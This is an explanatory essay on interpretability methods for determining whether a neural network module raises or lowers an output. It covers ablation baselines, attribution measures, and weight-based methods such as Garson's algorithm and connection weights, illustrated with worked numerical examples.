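# Determining the Sign of a Neural Network Module's Effect on Outputs

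## What it means for a module to raise or lower an output

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of hidden units, which hold intermediate values. The value a hidden unit takes on a given input is its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often treat a group of internal parts, such as a cluster of hidden units or a few attention heads in a language model, as a single unit called a module. The sign of a module's effect is whether it raises or lowers a particular output. A module that lowers an output is suppressive for that output.

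Direction matters because modules with opposite effects can look alike when only the size of the effect is measured. Suppose a network classifies images of handwritten digits, and one cluster of hidden units becomes active whenever an image contains the shape of a 7. The cluster might raise the score for "7", or it might leave that score alone and lower the score for "1", the digit people most easily confuse with a 7. A single number for the size of the cluster's influence can be the same in both cases. Even a separate number for each digit, if unsigned, doesn't show whether the cluster raises or lowers that digit's score. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, raised this objection to earlier descriptions of clusters, which gave only magnitudes, and used signed correlations to find, for example, a cluster correlated positively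 with "6" and negatively with "7".

The strength of a module's activity also does not determine whether it raises or lowers an output. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its activation is therefore never negative, but Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that it can raise or lower a prediction, depending on the weights around it.

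### From a small network to a transformer

Knittel, Lalama and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets*, use about the simplest network in which the question arises, with one layer of hidden units and one output:

hᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

y = Σᵢ vᵢhᵢ

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs x by its incoming weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias), and applies an activation function σ to the sum. Here σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output y is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight vᵢ. Training sets all the weights and biases. If the network has two hidden units, both with activation 0.73, and their outgoing weights are +3 and −2, they contribute +2.19 and −1.46, and the output is 0.73. Knittel and colleagues call units with a positive outgoing weight positive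 nodes and the others negative nodes. These labels reliably show the sign of a unit's contribution in this network because activations are never negative and the hidden units feed directly into the output, but most networks of interest meet neither condition.

A network that chooses among several answers has one output, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all answers. Logits of 2 and 1, for example, give probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has an arbitrary zero point, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus that of another, usually correct minus incorrect. However,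 this difference can rise either because the correct answer's logit rose or because the incorrect answer's logit fell.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Every layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted average of vectors computed at the current and earlier positions, transforming it, and adding the result to the stream at the current position. Feed-forward blocks, which contain hidden units much like those above, also add their outputs to the stream. At the end, a matrix W_U, the unembedding, converts the last vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because each part adds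 its output to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the logits as a sum of terms, one per head or feed-forward block, each equal to that part's output times W_U. A head's term is its direct effect, and computing it this way is called direct logit attribution. A normalisation step rescales the final vector, so the sum is exact only if one treats that scale as constant. Later layers also respond to what the head added, and the total effect includes those responses, so its sign can differ from that of the direct effect.

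### Four questions that share a name

"Does this module raise the output?" can mean at least four things. One of them involves only watching the network. Run it on a set of inputs, record the module's activation a and the output y each time, and compute the correlation

r = E[(a − E[a])(y − E[y])] / (sd(a) · sd(y)),

where E is the average over the inputs and sd the standard deviation. The sign of r is the correlational sign. It is positive if the output tends to be higher when the module is more active. The module may be the cause of that, or the inputs that activate it may also activate some other part of the network that does the raising.

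*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that copy a domain name or IP address out of a short record. It ranks the individual units within selected attention heads in two ways. The first ranking uses information gain, which is how much a unit's activation reveals about whether the prompt is a retrieval task or an ordinary one. The second uses how much the log-probability of the right answer falls when the unit is set to zero. The two rankings agreed on the most important unit in only one of five models. This suggests that observation is a poor substitute for intervention, but the evidence about signs is indirect, because information gain has no sign and concerns the type of prompt rather than the output.

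The interventional sign is the direction in which the output moves when someone deliberately changes the module's activity and keeps the input fixed. The change can be tiny or total, and this gives two different questions. For a tiny change the answer is the local derivative, ∂y/∂a, at the activation the module actually has. For a total change it is the effect of removal,

y(a) − y(b),

where b is the value put in place of a. Replacing activations with a fixed value is ablation, and the usual choices are zero (zero replacement) and the module's average over a set of inputs (mean replacement). Activation patching is the variant that puts in the activations from a different input. With the subtraction in this order, a positive result means the module was holding the output up. Some papers subtract the other way round, and a suppressive module then gets a positive number.

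*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to explain the difference between a derivative and removal. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Removing the first investment would reduce the final capital by $105,000, while removing the second would reduce it by $10,000, so most of the capital came from the first.

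In that example only the sizes change places, but in a network the derivative and the effect of removal can also have opposite signs. Suppose a later layer computes y = a − 2 · ReLU(a − 1), and the module's activation a is 1.5. The output is 0.5, and setting the activation to zero would reduce it to 0, so the module raises the output. But the derivative at 1.5 is −1, so a small increase in the activation would lower the output. The derivative can also be zero where removal has a large effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the standard example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its derivative is zero at any input on the flat part. Negative activations cause a simpler mismatch. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network whose hidden unit has activation −1 and whose output equals that activation. The derivative is +1, but the unit lowers the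 output from 0 to −1.

Multiplying the derivative by the activation fixes this last case, and in practice the product often closely matches the effect of removal. Using 100 photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters (groups of hidden units that look for one pattern across the image) from an image classifier and compared the drop in its score with several measures. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop, while activation alone, which people tend to look at first, had a correlation of 0.07. They warn that this test artificially favours the product, because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a derivative.

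The remaining question is whether the module helps or hurts the correct answer. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses "impact" in this sense: it sets a hidden unit to zero, measures the change in accuracy and loss, and chooses signs so that a positive impact means the network predicts better with the unit than without it. This is a question about performance, and a module can raise an output while making performance worse. Suppose a module adds exactly 1 to the logit for "7" on each of three images:

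| Image | Correct answer | Logit of "7" minus logit of "1", module removed | Same, module present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The module raises the output for "7" on all three images, but the network classifies all three correctly without it and only image A correctly with it. Conversely, an attention head that lowers the output for the correct answer on one kind of prompt may still be useful on others.

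Whether a module helps can depend on how performance is measured. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia language models prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label, A or B, of a fifth pair. Some attention heads supported the label that followed from the hidden rule, and others suppressed it. In the smallest model, on 500 prompts with rules about divisibility, replacing the outputs of both groups with zeros lowered the correct label's average log-probability advantage by 0.14 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit) but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. Together, then, the heads increased the correct label's average advantage but reduced accuracy. This is possible because large shifts on a few prompts can move the average, while accuracy changes only when an answer flips.

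### What "more of the module" means

A single hidden unit has one activation, so it is clear what increasing it means. A module of several units has a list of activations, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), so its effect on an output has no defined sign until someone specifies how the list should change. Three choices are common.

Presence against absence compares the module as it is with a baseline list b:

y(a) − y(b)

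Scaling multiplies all the activations by a common factor s and asks what happens as s grows from 1:

d/ds y(s·a) at s = 1, which equals Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

Each term of that sum is one unit's activation multiplied by its gradient. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls this score ActGrad and describes it as prone to noisy fluctuations. Kadir and colleagues multiply a head's output by (1 − β), with β between 0 and 1. A very small β gives the scaling derivative with its sign reversed, because the activity shrinks, and β = 1 sets the head's output to zero.

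Movement along a direction u, a list of numbers with total length 1, nudges the units in fixed proportions:

lim (y(a + εu) − y(a)) / ε as ε → 0, which equals Σᵢ uᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, obtain u from examples. They train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random images, and take u to be the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Their score for stripes and "zebra" is the share of zebra images on which moving the activations along u raises the zebra logit, so it depends only on the sign of the derivative.

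Two units with outgoing weights of opposite sign are enough to make these choices disagree. Let y = 2a₁ − 3a₂, where the activations (a₁, a₂) are (3, 1) on the current input and average (4, 1) over the data.

| Meaning of "more of the module" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, against zero | (6 − 3) − 0 | +3 |
| Presence, against the average | (6 − 3) − (8 − 3) | −2 |
| Scaling both activations up | 3 · 2 + 1 · (−3) | +3 |
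| Moving both units up equally | (2 − 3) / √2 | −0.71 |

The network is the same in every row. Each result is the dot product of the outgoing weights (2, −3) with a different list, which is either the activations, their difference from the average, or the chosen direction. If all the outgoing weights had the same sign, raising some activations without lowering any would move the output in the direction of that sign. When the weights have mixed signs, some such increases raise the output and others lower it.

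In the table, scaling the module up and comparing its presence with zero give the same sign only because the output is linear. Suppose a later unit caps the first contribution at 4, so that y = min(2a₁, 4) − 3a₂. The output is now 1, and setting both activations to zero lowers it to 0, so the module's presence still raises the output. But increasing both activations by 10% lowers the output to 4 − 3.3 = 0.7.

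Scoring each unit and adding up the scores, as Dhamdhere and colleagues do for the units of a filter, does not avoid the choice, because the sign of the sum can differ from the sign of the effect of removing the whole group. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for five common methods of scoring input features, the scores add up to the joint effect of removal for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

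Even where the effects of a module's parts add, the total can hide large opposing effects. In the smallest of Wang's models, on rules that mostly compare numbers with a threshold, zeroing eight supporting heads lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.25 nats, and zeroing six suppressive heads raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all fourteen changed it by 0.00, so they would appear to have no effect if treated as one module. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect does not show how many of the top heads are supporting or suppressive. Over the three models together, the twenty highest-ranked heads in each included 9 of 14 suppressive and 1 of 27 supporting assignments on the threshold rules, but 1 of 13 suppressive and 16 of 27 supporting assignments on the divisibility rules.

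### Relative to an output, a set of inputs and a baseline

The statement "Head 4 is suppressive" is incomplete without the output that the head lowers, the inputs on which it does so, and the baseline for comparison.

A module can lower one output while raising another. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a clear example in a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku-style grid. When a digit is already present in a column, one attention head lowers the logit for putting that digit anywhere else in the column and slightly raises it in the neighbouring columns. Replacing the output of a head specialised on columns 4 to 6 with its mean shifted the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by −0.17. A single answer's logit and probability can also move in opposite directions. If the answers "7" and "1" each start at 50%, a module that adds 1 to the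 logit of "7" and 2 to the logit of "1" cuts the probability of "7" to 27%.

The set of inputs matters just as much, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. Wang's six heads were suppressive on the threshold rules, but removing them on prompts that ask for antonyms lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so there they supported that answer. On prompts about capital cities, they were still suppressive. The word prompts also used a different readout, a single logit instead of a contrast between two labels, so the change of task may not explain all of the reversal.

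A module's effect can be averaged over inputs with or without its sign. If a module raises an output by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its average effect is 0 and its average absolute effect is 2. Neither average shows that the direction of the effect depends on the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for gradients averaged over noisy copies of an input. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, but the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

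*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary baseline, since nothing in training makes it the model's default. On the same prompts, replacing the outputs of Wang's fourteen heads with zero had no net effect, while replacing them with their mean lowered the correct label's advantage by 0.17 nats, with a confidence interval well away from zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a reason to expect such shifts. Replacing an activation deletes information, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name, the damage from that constant was 11% of the damage from zero for the median component, and 33% of the damage from the mean. By this estimate,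 most of the damage from zero replacement on this task comes from spoofing. Their damage score compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, so it counts any change as damage and cannot show the sign of an effect. The result still implies that a sign found by zero replacement alone deserves a check with another baseline, particularly when the effect is small.

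## Signed contributions and weight products, 1989 to 2004

Sanger's contribution analysis, published in 1989, was an early attempt to measure what each hidden unit does for each output on each input. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, give his definition of a contribution as a product of three numbers:

c = w · a · s

Here a is the hidden unit's activation on the current input, and w is the weight connecting that unit to the output unit. The last factor, s, is the sign of the target, which is +1 if the output should be high and −1 if it should be low. For a target t of 1 or 0, s equals 2t − 1. Sanger multiplied weight by activation because a large value of either has little effect if the other is small.

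The product w · a is the amount the hidden unit adds to the output unit's net input, which is the sum the output unit receives before applying its activation function. In a network with one hidden layer, the product's sign is therefore the interventional sign for zero replacement. Multiplying the product by s gives a contribution that is positive when the hidden unit pushes the output towards its target and negative when it pushes the output away.

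But the last factor, s, also hides whether the unit raises or lowers the output. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.8 and an output weight of −2, so it lowers the net input by 1.6 whatever the target is. Its contribution is +1.6 when the target is 0 and −1.6 when the target is 1. A unit with the same activation and a weight of +2 raises the output, but its contribution is also +1.6 when the target is 1. Anyone who still has the targets can recover w · a by multiplying by s again. The hidden direction becomes a problem when an analysis summarises contributions over many inputs.

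### From contributions to groups of units

Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. Each combination of an output unit, a hidden unit and an input pattern has a contribution, so the contributions form a three-dimensional array, which Sanger cut into two-dimensional slices. A slice for one output unit has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input pattern, and shows how the hidden units share responsibility for that output. A slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it is responsible for.

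He then ran principal components analysis (PCA) on each slice. For a single output unit, PCA first finds the weighted combination of hidden units' contributions that varies most across the input patterns. Each later step finds the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. These combinations are called components, and a hidden unit's loading on a component measures how strongly its contribution is tied to that component. Units with large loadings on the same component have contributions that vary together, so one can treat them as a module.

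A negative loading means only that a unit's contribution moves in the opposite direction to the contributions of units with positive loadings. It does not by itself mean that the unit lowers the output, because reversing all the signs in a component gives an equally good component.

### The dispute over the target's sign

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks trained with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that adds hidden units one at a time during training. Each new unit receives input from all the earlier ones. Every input and hidden unit also connects directly to the output, so they computed a contribution for each of these connections. They kept the target's sign in the calculation, and on one problem it interfered with their analysis.

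In the two-spirals problem, a network must determine which of two interlocking spirals a point (x, y) lies on. Each spiral has 97 points, and for every point on one spiral, the mirror-image point (−x, −y) lies on the other. Suppose the input x connects to the output with weight 1. At a point with x = 3, it adds 3 to the net input, and at the mirror image it adds −3. This difference could help the network tell the spirals apart, but the two points have opposite targets, so multiplying by s makes both contributions +3 (or both −3). Shultz and Elman found that their components did not distinguish mirror-image points or separate the spirals, even though the network did separate them.

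They suggested leaving out the target's sign, partly because a network has no access to targets when it computes an output. They acknowledged that without the sign, one can no longer tell helpful contributions from harmful ones. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, left it out and reported more interesting results.

Multiplying contributions by the target's sign can also create false groups. Take two hidden units with positive output weights, whose activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to each other and to the target. Their contributions, w · a, have a correlation of zero. If half the targets are high and half are low, multiplying both contributions by the target's sign raises the correlation to 0.75, because both now change sign whenever the target does. PCA would then put the two units in one group.

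In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane then dropped the standardisation as well. The earlier papers had applied PCA to correlations, which amounts to rescaling every contribution to a standard deviation of 1. Since the weights are fixed after training, the correlation between two units' contributions, w · a, is the correlation between their activations, with its sign reversed if the weights have opposite signs. A unit with a weight of 0.1 therefore counts as much as one with a weight of 10. Using covariances instead preserves the sizes of the weights.

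One of their tests was a continuous version of XOR ("exclusive or"). They divided a square of 100 input points into four quadrants, and the target was positive if exactly one of x and y was high. In the network they describe in detail, three components accounted for 96.0% of the variance in the contributions. Component 1 (44.3%) separated positive from negative targets, and hidden units 2, 3 and 4 all had major roles in it. Components 2 and 3 (26.1% and 25.6%) varied with the two inputs.

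On the two spirals, six components accounted for 97.9% of the variance. Components 2 and 4 together separated the spirals except for 11 points on each. The largest component, with 40.7%, mostly followed x, so the parts of the solution that varied most were not the ones that best distinguished the answers. A third problem asked whether the sum or product of two integers was greater than, less than or equal to another integer. The results of the three versions of the analysis compare as follows:

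| Problem | With target's sign, standardised | Without target's sign, standardised | Without target's sign, unstandardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | Quadrants separate, but no component has a clear role | Component 3 separates the targets | Component 1 separates the targets |
| Arithmetic | Components jointly separate answers and operations, but miss the integers | Largest components follow the inputs | Component 1 separates "greater" from "less", component 2 multiplication from addition |
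| Two spirals | Symmetries only | Symmetries only | Components 2 and 4 separate 172 of 194 points |

This is good evidence that the last version gives more readable components, though it comes from three small problems with three networks each, and the researchers judged readability by whether a plot made sense to them. Shultz and colleagues suggest that loadings could predict what a network loses when a unit is removed, but they did not remove any units.

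Dropping the target's sign also loses less information than it first appears to. When a component runs from negative to positive targets, as component 1 does on XOR, a unit's loading shows whether its w · a tends to be higher when the target is positive. One can also keep w · a and the target as separate columns and answer both questions separately.

Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, used a different third factor, the sign of the output unit's net input. The two definitions give the same result when the output is on the correct side of its threshold and opposite signs when it is on the wrong side, because Bullinaria's definition measures support for the answer the network gave rather than, as in Sanger's, the correct answer.

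Bullinaria also divided each contribution by the total net input, including the threshold. If the ratio is above 1, removing the contribution reverses the sign of the total and so changes the answer. For example, if the net input is +1.0 and one unit contributes +1.5, removing that unit leaves −0.5. In a simple model, every input pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but none did when it had more than about 150. A unit in a large network can therefore have a clear sign without ever deciding an answer by itself, which is one reason to study groups of units.

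### Garson's algorithm and the connection weight method

Computing contributions requires running the network on a set of inputs. Researchers in fields such as ecology and hydrology often used the weights alone to estimate how each input variable affected a prediction. The same calculation applies to a hidden unit that affects the output through later units.

*Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, by Kingston, Maier and Lambert, gives the basic rule that an input raises the output through a hidden unit if the weights into and out of that unit have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. This works because the usual activation functions never decrease as their input rises. If both weights are negative, for example, raising the input lowers the hidden unit's activation, which raises the output.

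Most networks have several such paths from each input, and the methods differ in how they combine them. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ for the weight from hidden unit j to the output. Garson's algorithm, from 1991, uses absolute values:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

Each hidden unit's outgoing weight is shared among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights into it, and dividing Gᵢ by the total over all inputs gives a percentage. The connection weight method, which Olden and Jackson introduced in 2002, adds up the signed products:

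Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ

The following network has three inputs and two hidden units, A and B, with outgoing weights of +2 and −1.

| Input | Weight into A | Weight into B | Path through A | Path through B | Connection weight | Garson's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 5 | +6 | −5 | +1 | 54.2% |
| x₂ | 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +4 | 19.4% |
| x₃ | −2 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −5 | 26.4% |

Garson's algorithm ranks x₁ first, but the connection weight method ranks it last because x₁'s two large paths nearly cancel. Garson's shares also don't show that x₂ raises the output and x₃ lowers it.

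Garson's formula has two published versions. In the version Kingston and colleagues print, vⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the outgoing weights have no influence. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* lists this as a drawback of the original algorithm, while *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the version above. Without vⱼ, the shares would be 56.3%, 20.8% and 22.9%, and the ranking would stay the same.

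Kingston and colleagues also adapted the algorithm to score hidden units by splitting each input's paths between them. In this network, A would get 62% and B 38%, but these shares don't reflect the negative sign of B's outgoing weight.

### How well the methods did in simulations

An earlier comparison of such methods had used real ecological data, for which nobody knows the true importance of each variable. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) instead generated data with known relationships, trained networks on the data, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the most common in ecology at the time, did worst.

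Later work left open whether connection weights were the better method. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological shortcomings, and found in new simulations that Garson's method did better on every sample. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomised one input at a time and measured its share of the network's predictive ability. Their results were as good as those from connection weights, but their method gives no sign, because a loss of predictive ability doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

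The conflict between the simulations may arise because cancellation is only sometimes right. In a network with two ReLU units that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, the signed products are +1 and −1. The connection weight is therefore zero, although x completely determines the output. Garson's method uses absolute values, which do not cancel, so it would count x as important. But if two opposing paths are active at once and offset each other, Garson's method exaggerates the input's importance. Which method performs better may therefore depend on the shapes of the relationships in the simulated data.

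All these comparisons score rankings of importance. None of the reported figures measures how often a method finds the correct sign, so 0.92 is not evidence of 92% sign accuracy.

Kingston and colleagues do report signs. They generated a time series in which each value equals 0.3 times the value one step back, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus noise. After they pruned a network to these three inputs and no hidden units, its weights were 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555. An earlier network, with fifteen inputs and two hidden units, also had the right signs for these three inputs, but its largest connection weights, 3.498 and 3.530, were on the values twelve and thirteen steps back, which the series does not use. The two networks had nearly the same plotted outputs and almost the same error (0.544 for the small one and 0.542 for the large one),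 so prediction error would not have revealed that the largest weights were meaningless.

Importance estimates can also change when a network is retrained. de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, trained 50 networks on a survey of bus passengers in Granada, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of each variable differed widely between networks, both for connection weights and for three other methods, so they proposed averaging over all 50. Averaging makes sense for learning about bus passengers, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what a module does in one particular network, since the 50 networks may actually work differently.

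The size of a connection weight also depends on the input's units. *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance* criticises weight-based methods for ignoring how the inputs were scaled before training. Signs are less sensitive to units, because changing an input from metres to kilometres multiplies all its weights by the same positive number.

### Where the signs of weights mislead

If the hidden units are linear, the connection weight is exactly the slope of the output with respect to the input, and its sign is right everywhere. With sigmoid units, as de Oña and Garrido's formula for the derivative shows, each path also has a slope factor:

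∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) · vⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j and y is the output's net input. (A sigmoid at the output adds one more positive factor, which can't change the sign.) The slope factor is at most 0.25, when the activation is 0.5, and it is close to zero when the unit is saturated, meaning that its activation is near 0 or 1. For x₁ in the network above, the sign of the effect depends on which unit is saturated:

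| Activation of A | Activation of B | Slope of the output with respect to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 · 6 − 0.25 · 5 = +0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0099 · 6 − 0.25 · 5 = −1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 · 6 − 0.0099 · 5 = +1.45 |

The connection weight of x₁ is +1 in every row, but x₁ is the only input whose effect is in doubt as to sign, because its paths have different signs. Garson's algorithm ranks this input highest. The effects of x₂ and x₃ can't change sign, because each input's paths all have the same sign and positive slope factors can shrink a path's contribution but never reverse it. Checking whether an input's paths all have the same sign is more informative than looking at either method's total.

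Saturation might also explain the oversized network of Kingston and colleagues. Very large weights into a saturated hidden unit would have little effect on the network's predictions, although they do not test this in their paper.

The sign of an outgoing weight is also an unreliable guide to a unit's effect when activations can be negative, as they can with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a common activation function that ranges from −1 to 1. The sign of a tanh unit's outgoing weight is arbitrary because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of all the unit's incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The path products and w · a also stay the same, even though the outgoing weight has changed sign.

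For a sigmoid unit, even w · a can change sign when the network is rewritten without changing its outputs. Suppose the outgoing weight is +2 and the activation is 0.8, so that w · a = +1.6. Reversing the signs of the incoming weights and bias changes the activation to 0.2. If the outgoing weight becomes −2 and the output's bias rises by 2, the outputs are the same for every input, but w · a is now −0.4. The two values differ by 2 for every input, and subtracting the unit's average contribution removes this constant. This further supports the approach of Shultz and colleagues, because covariances ignore such a constant unless the contributions are first multiplied by the target's sign, which makes it vary from input to input.

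Contributions and weight products are both less reliable in networks with further layers. A contribution counts only a unit's direct connection to the output, as does direct logit attribution, its modern form in language models. In a cascade-correlation network, earlier hidden units also feed later ones. Suppose a hidden unit with an activation of 1 connects to the output with weight +1 and to a later ReLU unit with weight +2, and the later unit connects to the output with weight −1.5. The first unit's contribution is +1, but the path through the later unit subtracts 3, so its total effect is −2.

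The connection weight method can include the longer path, and the CRAN overview of NeuralNetTools, an R package, describes this ability to handle several hidden layers as an advantage. Here the sum of the path products is 1 + 2 · (−1.5) = −2, which is correct. But suppose other units send −5 to the later unit. Its net input is then −3 with the earlier unit present and −5 without it, so its activation is zero either way. The longer path therefore has no effect, and the earlier unit raises the output by 1. The sum of the path products is still −2 because the weights have not changed, so its sign is now wrong.

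## Removing a group of units: one measure that loses the sign and one that keeps it

Removing a group of units and running the network again measures the group's total effect, which avoids the problem that longer paths cause for weight products. The change in the output has a sign on each input, but combining the changes over many inputs can lose it. Two experiments from 2018 removed groups of units in nearly the same way, but only one kept the sign of the changes.

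### Mean replacement and the root mean square

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, divided the units of each layer into communities, which are groups of units with similar connections to the neighbouring layers. To find out what a community does, they applied mean replacement to all its units, with averages over the training data, and compared the outputs before and after. If yⱼ(n) is output j on input n, zⱼ(n) is the same output after the replacement, and N is the number of inputs, the effect of community c on output j is

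v(c, j) = √( (1/N) · Σₙ (yⱼ(n) − zⱼ(n))² )

This is the root mean square of the change. Squaring makes a rise of 0.3 and a fall of 0.3 count the same, so the measured effect is never negative.

In 2018, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino used the signs of the weights when grouping units into communities. Their 2017 paper, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, had treated two units as connected if the absolute value of the weight between them reached a threshold. The 2018 method recorded positive and negative connections separately, so units that raise a later unit and units that lower it could end up in different communities. It then used an unsigned number to describe what each community does.

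The root mean square did solve the threshold problem in the researchers' earlier summaries. Those summaries drew a link between two communities if a large enough share of the possible connections existed, and the resulting picture changed greatly with the threshold. The new measure needs no threshold and gives a separate number for every community and output.

The researchers first tested the measure on data with a known structure. They generated the data from three independent networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 units, then trained one larger network on all of it and set the number of communities to three per layer. Each community affected only the outputs of one of the three original networks, so the measure found the right outputs. However, the test could not show the direction of these effects, even though the researchers knew every weight in the original networks and about half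 were negative.

The missing sign made results on images hard to interpret. Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to classify 20 × 20-pixel drawings of ten shapes, and found that a group of pixels at the centre mattered mainly for "Cross", "Ribbon" and "Face". Crosses and ribbons have lines through the centre, while faces are blank there, so coloured pixels in the centre presumably raise the first two outputs and lower the third. The measure, however, gives positive numbers for all three. They noted that it shows which pixels the network uses together, "but we do not know how these pixels were used". They guessed the directions of the effects from the average drawing of each shape, and said that checking some of these guesses would require another method.

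Another of their networks predicted the price indices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months. It used past taro prices to predict the radish price, but the measure doesn't show whether expensive taro raises or lowers the radish forecast. A linear model would show this because its coefficients have signs, but the one they fitted for comparison made worse forecasts than the network.

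A month later, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, applied the same measure to single hidden units. Each unit got a row of numbers, one for every input and output, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then approximated the whole table V as a product of two smaller tables:

V ≈ T · U

Each row of U describes a "task", a typical pattern of inputs used and outputs affected. Each row of T gives the amount of each task in one unit's role. This technique, non-negative matrix factorization, allows no negative entries. The benefits are that tasks cannot cancel each other and that units in different layers can share a task.

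An unsigned measure meets this requirement, but it gives opposite effects the same value. Two units with the same activations and outgoing weights of +2 and −2 have the same row, so the factorization cannot separate them. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which range of input values leads to which range of output values.

They could have met the requirement and kept the sign by giving each output two columns, one for how much a unit raises it and one for how much the unit lowers it, with a zero in the column that doesn't apply. But this needs a signed effect to start from, and the obvious way to get one fails with mean replacement.

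### Why averaging does not bring the sign back

The obvious way is to leave out the square and average the raw changes. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum of activations, where unit k has activation oₖ, average activation ōₖ and outgoing weight wₖ. Replacing a module's activations with their averages changes the output by

y − z = Σₖ wₖ(oₖ − ōₖ),

where the sum runs over the units in the module. On a single input this can be positive or negative. But oₖ − ōₖ averages to zero over the data, by the definition of an average, so the average change is zero for every module, whatever its weights. For a module of one unit, the root mean square is |w| times the standard deviation of the activation. It reflects the size of the weight correctly and loses only the sign.

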